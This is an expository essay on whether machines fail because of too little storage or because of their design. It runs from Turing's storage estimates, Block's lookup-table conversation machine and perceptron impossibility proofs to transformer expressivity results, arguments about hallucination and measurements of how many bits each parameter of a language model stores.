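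Addition shows how much storage a rule can save on a useful task. There are 10^20 ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, and each sum takes up to 35 bits, so a table of all the answers would need about 3.5 × 10^21 bits. Children learn to add one column at a time, which requires only the result for each pair of digits, with or without a carry. That makes 200 cases. Each result is a digit (4 bits) and a new carry (1 bit), so all the cases fit into 1,000 bits. A few more bits keep track of the column. The method also works on longer numbers, whereas the table of answers would grow a hundredfold for every extra digit.

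Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* responds to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Levesque replaced it with a room where someone who cannot add uses a book to sum twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every case would need 10^200 entries, so nobody could make one. Any book that fits in the room has to set out a procedure that works on the digits, and Levesque held that this procedure is simply addition. If he is right, limited storage can count in a machine's favour, because a small machine that gets all the sums right cannot have looked them up.

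Chess turned out to need little storage as well. In 1982 David Horne wrote a chess program for the Sinclair ZX81, a cheap home computer, that fitted into 672 bytes (5,376 bits). It played badly, left out castling, promotion and capturing *en passant*, and relied on the computer's built-in routines for things like the display. The ACE as Turing proposed it would have had about eleven times as much storage as the program took up. Small storage is therefore a good explanation of why a Brunsviga didn't play chess, but a poor one for a machine like the ACE.

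One can seldom work out how much storage a task needs. Writing a program for the task proves that its length is enough, but proving that nothing shorter would do is much harder. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov and others showed that no general method can find the shortest program for a given output. Counting settles easy cases, such as a game-playing machine with too little storage to hold the position on the board. For a task like conversation, one usually cannot prove that a machine failed because its storage was too small, and the only way to prove that the storage was large enough is to write a program that fits in it and does the task.

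### Storage outside the machine

Turing explained digital computers by comparing them with a person who follows a book of rules and has an unlimited supply of paper. The paper greatly extends what the person can do. Few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but many can with pencil and paper, although their brains have no more capacity than before. ENIAC could similarly record intermediate results on punched cards for its operators to feed back in later, but its figure in the 1948 table leaves these cards out.

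In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin described an extreme case, a universal machine whose moving part has only four states, which is 2 bits of storage by Turing's measure. The moving part reads and writes six symbols on an unlimited tape. With a suitable tape, the machine can carry out any computation that any digital computer can, though far too slowly to be practical. The tape holds everything else the machine needs, including the program.

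Turing's claim still holds in this example if the tape counts as part of the storage. But then anyone who claims that small storage limits a machine has to specify what counts as part of the machine, because the moving part alone is one of the most limited machines imaginable, but with its tape it is universal.

### How many responses a task demands

The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. He wanted to know how many different responses a controller needs to keep things steady. His answer was the law of requisite variety, which the Cybernetics Society quotes as "only variety can destroy variety". Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities, or the logarithm of that number.

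Suppose something knocks a dial to one of eight positions, and a machine is supposed to return it to zero. If the machine can turn the dial by any number of notches from none to seven, it always succeeds. If it can only leave the dial alone or turn it by one notch, it can at best reduce the eight possible positions to four, with 0 and 1 both ending at 1, 2 and 3 both ending at 3, and so on.

More generally, suppose that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, as they do with the dial. Then each response can bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome, so with R responses, at most R disturbances can lead to that outcome. Handling D disturbances therefore leaves at least D/R different outcomes. In bits, the remaining variety is at least log₂ D − log₂ R.

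This gives Turing's view some further support. A machine that must choose among R responses according to what has happened needs at least R different states, and so at least log₂ R bits of storage. If its environment requires a thousand different responses, a machine with 9 bits (512 states) will fail at some of them, however clever its program. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, connected the law of requisite variety with a theorem of Claude Shannon's about noisy communication. When a second channel is added to carry corrections, the amount of error it can remove depends on how much information that channel can carry.

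However, the law depends on the assumption that different disturbances need different treatment. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that has to find food and avoid poisons in complicated surroundings with only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. These are normally enough, because it doesn't need a separate response for each poison. The same source notes that buffering can reduce variety without any control. A spring that pulled the dial back to zero would deal with all eight disturbances without selecting a response to each.

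A machine in complicated surroundings does not necessarily need a large store. How much it needs to store depends on how many differences in those surroundings call for different behaviour. A bacterium can ignore almost all of them, but a partner in conversation can ignore few, because changing one word in a question may change the right answer.

### Replacing the program with a table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the American philosopher Block, describes a machine with almost no program and an enormous store. Block was arguing against the idea that an ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says is enough for intelligence. He began with all the strings of sentences that a person could type within an hour. There are finitely many, so a very large and clever team could in principle go through them and pick out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly.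 To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

The machine searches this list for its replies. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth. It continues like this for an hour. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team had thought of every reply in advance.

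Block's machine would be extremely versatile in conversation, whether or not it is intelligent. Its program only compares strings, so all its range comes from storage. Block wrote that the whole point of the machine is to "substitute memory for intelligence". In principle, then, a simple program with enough storage can produce any behaviour of limited length, as with the yes-or-no table.

The table would need an absurd amount of storage, as Block knew. He took an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, arbitrarily supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1,500 strings. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, attempted a more careful estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He let the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time,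 mostly using the 10,000 most common words. That gives about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom, so it could not hold the inputs for a single turn even at one per cubic Planck length. For fifty exchanges McDermott gave a total of about 10^17,500 positions in the conversation, although his figure of 10^367 inputs per turn gives 10^18,350.

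Keeping track of such a conversation takes little storage. Picking out one of 10^18,350 positions takes log₂ 10^18,350 bits, or about 61,000, which is close to the storage Turing planned for the ACE. So a computer designed in the 1940s could almost have held a full record of what the interrogator had typed during the hour. But storing a ready-made reply for every possible record would take more room than the universe has. A program that works out its reply needs an amount of storage somewhere between these two, and neither calculation shows where.

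One of McDermott's examples shows how a program saves so much storage. If the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later, Block's machine needs a separate set of continuations for every name he could have given, all identical apart from the name. An ordinary program stores the name once and looks it up when the question comes. A ten-letter name takes 80 bits at 8 bits per letter, and storing it replaces an astronomical number of duplicates. McDermott did not allow Block's machine such devices, because anyone who adds enough of them is writing a conversation program and faces all the difficulties of AI research.

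Block replied to worries about size that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He suggested ways to shrink it, such as limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but he conceded that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion in its size. McDermott doubted Block's claim that the machine would have only the intelligence of a toaster. He argued that someone could in theory make the machine's table by automatically working out all of an intelligent program's answers beforehand, and that it's not obvious the result would be less intelligent than the program.

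Physical limits matter more than logical possibility for what real machines can do. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated the longest Turing test that a physically possible machine could pass by looking up stored answers. A table of answers takes up space, and a signal needs time to cross it, so a very large table would be too slow. In a 2015 post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he put the limit at a few seconds at most. More storage therefore cannot replace a good program in a longer conversation.

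### Turing's billion digits

Turing thought that conversation needed about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with that capacity to play the imitation game well. An average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questioning.

He based the figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He inclined to the lower end, and had also used 10^10 in his 1947 lecture, according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*. He believed that only a very small fraction of this capacity served the higher kinds of thinking, and that most of it probably held visual impressions. If that fraction is a tenth or less, 10^10 bits leaves at most 10^9 for thinking. He said he would be surprised if the game took more, "at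 any rate against a blind man", presumably because such an opponent would ask less about how things look.

Every step in Turing's estimate is a guess. Had he started from 10^15 and kept the same fraction, he would have reached 10^14, a hundred thousand times as much. He also assumed, without argument, that a machine would use its storage about as efficiently as a brain does. He acknowledged that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive kind".

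As a check on the scale, Turing put the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. This is about right, since the edition has about 44 million words, which at six characters a word and five to eight bits a character is 1.3 to 2.1 billion bits. By comparison, 10^9 bits looks modest for a machine that has to talk about anything. The encyclopaedia has twice the capacity he asked for and still can't hold a conversation, so although too little storage can limit what a machine does, enough storage doesn't guarantee that it can converse.

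Turing did not expect hardware to be the obstacle. He thought 10^7 bits were practicable with the techniques of 1950, and that the parts of a computer corresponding to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He was right about capacity. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had far more than 10^9 bits on its disk, but no program could play the game to his standard. As late as 2013, McDermott wrote that no program had come close. Language models have since passed five-minute versions of the test, but they use far more than 10^9 bits of storage, so it remains open whether a billion would have been enough.

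Turing thought the hard part was filling the store with the right contents. He reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so 10^9 digits would take him a million days, or more than 2,700 years. He suggested that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". The sixty people would reach 10^9 digits only if they never took a day off, since 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10^9. At 250 working days a year, they would finish three quarters of the work.

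Turing proposed writing a much shorter program that could learn, and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the mechanism is simple enough, a few people can program it, and teaching supplies the rest. The machine would still need the large store, but nobody would have to write out its contents by hand.

Turing noted that if a teacher can only reward or punish, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Each one is a single yes or no, so it carries at most 1 bit. Filling 10^9 bits would therefore take a billion of them, or almost 32 years at one a second. Turing gave the example of a child who has to learn a poem by guessing each word and is hit for every mistake, and who would end up very sore. He therefore wanted other channels, such as a simple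 language in which the teacher could give the machine orders.

Turing built one such child machine himself and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. If such a machine fails to learn something, it may have too little storage, but it may also have the wrong mechanism or a poor teacher. Turing did not expect to find a good mechanism on the first attempt, so he proposed to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then change the mechanism and try again.

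## The case that limits belong to a design and can be proved for it

If a machine has the wrong mechanism for a task, as Turing's child machine might, more storage will not help. Mathematicians have proved this for a few designs. Unlike any number of observed failures, a proof also covers machines of the same design that nobody has built yet, however large.

The classic example is the perceptron, a trainable network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. The simplest kind has a few inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

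### Exclusive-or

A hallway light with a switch at each end may be on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. Suppose a perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding lines 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts line 4.

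Training cannot help, because no correct weights exist. Making the perceptron larger doesn't help either. If someone adds a million inputs and holds them fixed while the original two vary, the new inputs only add a constant to the total. This has the same effect as changing the threshold, so the contradiction remains.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network in which the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives each input with weight 1, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2.

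| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

This network has seven adjustable numbers, and the two-input perceptron has three. The network can do what even a perceptron with a million weights cannot, because of how its numbers are arranged.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

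Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied a more powerful version of the machine, which classifies pictures in two stages. In the first stage, many simple functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on each compute a 0 or a 1 from part of the picture X. In the second, the machine decides that the picture has a given property if α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ, where the α's are adjustable weights. They had to restrict the first stage to prove anything interesting, because otherwise one of its functions could decide whether the picture has the property, and the second stage would merely pass on the answer.

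Some properties, such as convexity, turned out to be easy for a perceptron to test. A figure is convex unless a point between two of its points lies outside it, so the perceptron can use functions that each depend on just three points.

It is much harder to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot tell connected figures from disconnected ones if each of its first-stage functions depends only on points within a circle of some fixed diameter. They used only four figures in the proof. Each has three long parallel lines, with one short link at the left end and one at the right. Each link joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. The figure is connected if the links go to different lines, but if both go to the same line, the remaining line is separate.

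If the lines are long enough, no circle contains both links. Let S be the machine's total when both links go to the top line. Moving the left link to the bottom line changes the total by some amount a, moving the right link changes it by b, and moving both changes it by a + b. The machine therefore needs

S ≤ θ, S + a > θ, S + b > θ and S + a + b ≤ θ.

Adding the two conditions with "≤" gives 2S + a + b ≤ 2θ, while adding the two with ">" gives 2S + a + b > 2θ. These results contradict each other in the same way as in the exclusive-or proof, with two links in place of two inputs.

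The problem remains even if the functions can depend on scattered points, as long as each depends on at most k of them. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, reproduced on the website Daily Papert, Minsky and Papert state that no value of k is enough to recognize connectedness, even if the figures consist of whole squares on an infinite chessboard.

The book also covers parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Exclusive-or is parity for two bits. For n bits, at least one first-stage function has to depend on all n of them. If each function depends on at most k bits, we can average the machine's total over every reordering of the string. Reordering doesn't change the parity, so the average must be on the correct side of the threshold. The average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of 1s. As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer changes n times,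 so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least n.

These theorems do not entirely separate design from size. They allow any number of first-stage functions but limit how much of the picture each one can take in, even as the picture grows. Without that limit, one can build a perceptron that tests for connectedness on any given grid. According to Minsky and Papert, a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around requires functions that each depend on many hundreds of points. They also granted that a perceptron could in principle compute any property with an astronomically large set of functions. So when people say that a design cannot do a task, they sometimes mean that the machine would have to grow absurdly fast as the task gets longer, as with Block's table of conversations.

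The theorems help explain a pattern in the experiments of the 1960s. Minsky and Papert reported that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that making them larger or running them longer seldom helped much. For connectedness and parity, at least, the proofs show that a perceptron with restricted functions would have failed even if it had been larger or better trained. Someone who saw only the experiments might have blamed its size or training.

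### The conjecture about several layers

None of this applies to networks with hidden units, as Minsky and Papert knew. Their doubts about such networks concerned learning. For a single layer, a simple training procedure always finds correct weights if any exist. This guarantee did not impress them much, because a machine with finitely many settings could also succeed by trying them all, and the time taken is what matters. But nobody had an equally good procedure for hidden units, and they saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over to machines with several layers.

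They called it an important research problem to clarify or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but offered no theorem for this judgement. The passage comes in the last chapter, which Liu describes in *reading perceptron book* as mostly interpretation. A reader who had just worked through a dozen chapters of proofs might easily have taken it for more than an intuition.

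Rumelhart and colleagues found a procedure that worked. The threshold had been one obstacle, because if a unit jumps from 0 to 1, a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect and so doesn't show which way to move the weight. They replaced the jump with the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the unit's weighted input plus an adjustable constant. With this curve, one can calculate how the output error depends on every weight, working backwards through the layers from the output. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

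Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and only two runs got stuck. They also trained networks on parity for strings of two to eight bits, using at least as many hidden units as bits. The hidden units came to act as a counter, with one more unit switching on for each additional 1 (or, in some solutions, each additional 0). They conceded that they could not guarantee a solution, but concluded that the pessimism about multilayer machines had been "misplaced".

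The evidence for this conclusion was thin. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and in most of their experiments the network saw every possible case during training, so it did not have to generalise. They found their early results on larger problems encouraging. Decades of further work have settled the matter, and today's language models are all multilayer networks trained with descendants of this procedure.

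Networks with hidden units do not refute the 1969 theorem about exclusive-or, because their design differs from the one in the proof. Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, neural networks are Snow White, who survives when Papert and Minsky, as the huntsman, are sent to kill her with a book.

### Transformers that answer at once

Researchers have also proved limits for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer represents each symbol of its input as a list of numbers and has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every position, a weighted average of the lists at other positions. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different weights, and a small network then processes the result at each position. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer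 input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. The theorems below apply to a transformer that answers without writing anything first.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, began with hard attention, in which each head takes its value only from the position with the highest score. He proved that someone who knows the network can fix a small share of the input bits so that the heads attend to them, layer by layer, and the output depends on at most c of the other bits, where c does not grow with input length. If c is 50 and 900 bits of a 1,000-bit input remain free, at least 850 of those have no effect on the output. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the answer is wrong for one of the two strings.

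The same argument shows that such a transformer cannot check whether the brackets in a long string match. But it can check that a string contains no 0s, because a single head can search for a 0, and finding one settles the question. The proof works only for tasks in which fixing a modest share of the symbols does not determine the answer.

Real transformers use soft attention, which gives some weight to every position. If a head spreads its weight evenly over n positions, changing one bit shifts the average by only 1/n. Hahn proved that one bit's effect on a whole network's output also shrinks as the string gets longer, assuming the network's operations are smooth enough. The probability the network assigns to a string having an odd number of 1s approaches 1/2 as the string gets longer, whether or not the number is odd.

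But a network is still correct if it gives the right answer a probability just above 1/2. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it gets parity right for strings of any length. The first layer averages the bits to find the proportion of 1s, and uses it to mark the position whose number equals the count of 1s. The second layer tests whether that position is odd or even. With the free constant in their formula set to 1, the correct answer for a string of length 1,000 gets a probability of about 0.5000004, which a computer that kept only a few digits would round to 0.5.

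Chiang and Cholak also found that layer normalisation can make the network confident. Transformers normally include this step, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. The proof for soft attention assumes that each operation is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Layer normalisation can break this assumption, because when two lists differ only in whether a tiny number is positive or negative, rescaling can make the difference large. However, every implementation they knew of adds a small constant to the formula for numerical stability, and with that constant the confidence again falls as strings get longer.

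Although a transformer can compute parity, theirs did not learn to do so from examples. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed that training tends to miss the weights that make the output sensitive to every bit of a long string because those weights are isolated, meaning that slightly different weights no longer work. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey from August 2026, still lists parity among the weaknesses of transformers and mentions experiments in which trained models failed on longer strings. But it overstates the theorem in saying that, under the smoothness assumption, transformers cannot compute parity at arbitrary lengths. The handmade network without layer normalisation is smooth, and it computes parity correctly for every string.

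In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a bound on transformers that does not depend on confidence. They assumed that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, and that the number of digits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit of threshold units, which are simple perceptrons, can do everything such a transformer does. The circuit also has a fixed number of layers, although its width may grow as some power of the input's length.

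Such circuits can compute parity, but they probably cannot follow a long series of dependent steps. For example, a ball is hidden under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups many times. Work by David Barrington in the 1980s implies that no circuit of this kind can always compute where the ball ends up, unless a widely believed conjecture about circuits is false. With four cups, such a circuit can. So this limit on transformers rests on a theorem and an unproved conjecture.

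### Writing out the steps

A model with a chain of thought writes intermediate text before its answer and reads that text as it continues. To find the parity of the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, it can write "odd, odd, even, odd". For each word, it only has to find the next bit and combine it with the previous word by exclusive-or. With the cups, a transformer can write down where the ball is after every swap, so it can follow a thousand swaps one at a time instead of all in one pass.

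Hahn had already pointed out that his theorems do not cover this case. He cited a 2019 result by Jorge Pérez and colleagues that a transformer with hard attention can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on how much it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal later worked out how much each length of text adds, assuming a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation:

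| Steps the model may write, for an input of length n | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only slightly more than when it answers at once |
| Proportional to n | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including parity and the five cups |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of n |

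Writing lets the model base each step on the results of earlier ones, without additional parameters. Turing might have claimed this gain as support for his own view, since the written text is extra storage, like the paper he gave his human computer. But storage alone does not explain the gain. A longer input also gives the model more text to consult, yet the limit on what it can compute when answering at once holds for inputs of every length.

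These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Since 2024, though, developers have trained many leading models to reason in long chains of thought. The bounds on answering without intermediate steps still hold for the networks inside these models, but not for the models as people normally use them.

### Limits that hold at any scale

A few limits apply to every computer. The best known is that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer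 about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The proof assumes only that H is a program and that it must handle every program, so it applies to a language model of any size, with or without a chain of thought, and even to one that can run other software. But a program that runs in limited storage without further input must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a larger computer could in principle determine which by running it for long enough. No single computer can do this for every program, because there is no upper bound on how much storage programs use.

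Several researchers have used such arguments to claim that language models must hallucinate, which means stating falsehoods as if they were facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents hallucination as one of five limits that more scale cannot remove. One of its theorems concerns a model that has to answer yes or no to every question about whether a program halts. If the model made only finitely many mistakes, a finite table of correct answers could fix them all. The model and the table together would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

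The proof is sound, but it applies only to models that must answer yes or no. A model could instead run each program for a million steps, answer "it halts" if the program stops within that time, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never state a falsehood, although it would leave infinitely many questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues mention this possibility and object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". That is true, but incompleteness is different from hallucination and, for most purposes, much less harmful.

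Another theorem by Mohsin and colleagues covers ordinary questions as well. They take any list of models that a computer can generate and pair each model with a different question. They then define the "true" answer to each question as something other than the paired model's answer, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. They conclude that models which never hallucinate are mathematically impossible, and that checking one model with another cannot help.

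This conclusion goes too far. The "truth" in the proof is a set of answers chosen to disagree with the models on the list, not a fact about the world such as the capital of France. These answers are computable, as the paper says, so some program gets every question right, but it is not on the list. The theorem therefore shows that no such list contains a model for every possible set of correct answers, not that there is a set of answers that every possible model gets wrong. Any departure from the chosen answer also counts as a hallucination in the proof, so an honest "I don't know" would count as one.

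The paper also claims that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the printed proof contains a slip. It assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model gets only one question. Assigning the questions to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on would repair the proof, though the objection about the choice of "truth" would remain.

Proofs about arbitrary facts come closer to how people use language models. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general principles, so a model answering from memory must have seen it. Mohsin and colleagues give a formula for the number of training examples a model needs to learn m arbitrary yes-or-no facts. In their formula, this number grows without limit as the permitted error rate shrinks. That seems too pessimistic unless some examples are wrong, since m correct examples, one for each fact, are enough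 to memorise them all.

In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a limit on calibrated models, meaning models for which the things they give a 70 per cent chance are true about 70 per cent of the time. Under some further technical conditions, such a model must hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern, at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

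A year later, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues rejected the claim that every language model must hallucinate. They described a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. It would have few uses, but it is a counterexample to the general claim. It also suggests a practical remedy, since a model that can look up a birthday does not have to remember it. How often real models hallucinate still has to be measured.

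### The price of changing a premise

A proof applies to exactly those machines that meet its premises, and designers are usually free to build a machine that doesn't. Mohsin and colleagues themselves suggest different forms of attention and better ways of looking things up, although they present their limits as intrinsic. But there is usually a price for dropping a premise:

| What is impossible | Premise to drop | Price |
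|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or with a perceptron | The inputs feed directly into a single unit | No guarantee that training finds correct weights |
| Following any number of swaps of five cups with a transformer (if the conjecture holds) | The model answers at once | More computation for every step it writes |
| Avoiding false answers about which programs halt | The model has to answer yes or no | Many questions get no answer |

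A proof is a better basis for prediction than a run of failures because anyone can check whether the next machine meets its premises. They do not have to decide whether it is "the same kind of machine", which was the difficulty with Marcus's bet on GPT-4. A machine that doesn't meet the premises may still fail, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to.

Unproved claims about a design are harder to apply. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that language models merely predict patterns and lack the inborn faculty that lets children learn language, so they cannot tell possible human languages from impossible ones. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested this claim on GPT-2 small, a transformer from 2019, and on LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They trained both on ordinary English, English with every sentence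 reversed, and English in which the position of a negation depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words.

GPT-2 learned ordinary English best. Its final prediction error was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed English as on ordinary English. The rule about odd and even sentences made English clearly harder to learn on a small dataset, but made almost no difference on BabyLM, a standard collection of text. The LSTMs did about equally well on all three versions.

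Neither design has an inborn language faculty, so Chomsky's reason applies to both, yet they behaved differently. The results for GPT-2 count against his claim, though learning something more slowly is weaker than recognising it as impossible. Wang and Ma trained only one model of each kind in each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

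## Whether more capacity removed the limits of smaller models

Turing could not use desk calculators to test his explanation that small storage limited machines, because nobody built the same calculator with a thousand times the storage. Developers can run this test on neural networks, because they often train one design in several sizes on the same text. If small storage caused the failures of the small versions, those failures should disappear in the large ones.

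### How much a parameter stores

Turing counted storage in bits, while developers give the size of a network in parameters. A parameter usually takes up 16 bits on a disk, but most of those bits record nothing about the training data. To find out how many do, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of people who do not exist:

1. They gave each invented person a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work, nearly all chosen at random.
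2. They turned these facts into English sentences, with many different wordings, and trained a network from scratch on nothing else.
3. From the network's accuracy on the facts, they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored.
4. They divided this by the number of parameters.

Because the facts are random, the information they contain can be calculated exactly. There are 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 subjects (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0). The choice of pronoun adds 1 bit, and the city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. The total is almost 48 bits per person. With a million people, recording which of the 160 million possible names are in use takes about 9 more bits per person, which brings the whole set to about 56 million bits.

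Allen-Zhu and Li found that a slightly modernised GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter at every size they tried, so storing the facts about the million people would take about 28 million parameters. Other transformer designs had similar capacities. But networks stored 2 bits per parameter only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce the 2-bit capacity, but rounding them to 4 reduced it to 0.7.

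Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure for small GPT-2-style transformers by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. Compressing such a string with an untrained model still takes about 704 bits. If training has made the right symbols more likely, the string can be encoded in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorised. They increased the number of strings for each model until the total saving stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across the models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

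The two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a network had learned from varied English sentences, while Morris and colleagues counted every bit by which a model shortened the code. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats them as the ends of a range, 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which very small transformers memorised random labels and stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the range is not universal. In all these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

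Dividing Turing's estimate for conversation, 10^9 bits, by each figure gives the size of network he would have needed:

| What counts as storage | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 10^9 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Space on the disk | 16 | 62 million |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 280 million |
| Facts presented 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 500 million |
| Facts presented 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 1 billion |
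| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 1.3 billion |

Turing's definition, which counts possible states, corresponds to the first row. The other rows are closer to how he intended to use the storage. Those rows fall within the range of the original GPT-2 models, which had 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but soon drifted off the subject, so in 2019 a machine of roughly the size Turing had in mind still could not hold a conversation.

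### The same design at many sizes

Larger models of one design do predict text better, and by a regular amount. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in one formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a trillion tokens of text, the formula gives:

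| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.22 | 10.8% |
| 10 billion | 2.03 | 13.1% |
| 100 billion | 1.94 | 14.3% |
| No limit | 1.87 | 15.4% |

Each tenfold increase in model size shrinks the formula's size term by a factor of 2.2. The data term shrinks only with more data, and the constant 1.69 remains because text is partly unpredictable. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the published constants fit the data poorly, but their corrected formula has the same form. Increasing size therefore removes part of the error at a predictable rate. However, the formula covers only average prediction error, or loss, and does not specify which tasks a model with a given loss will be able to do.

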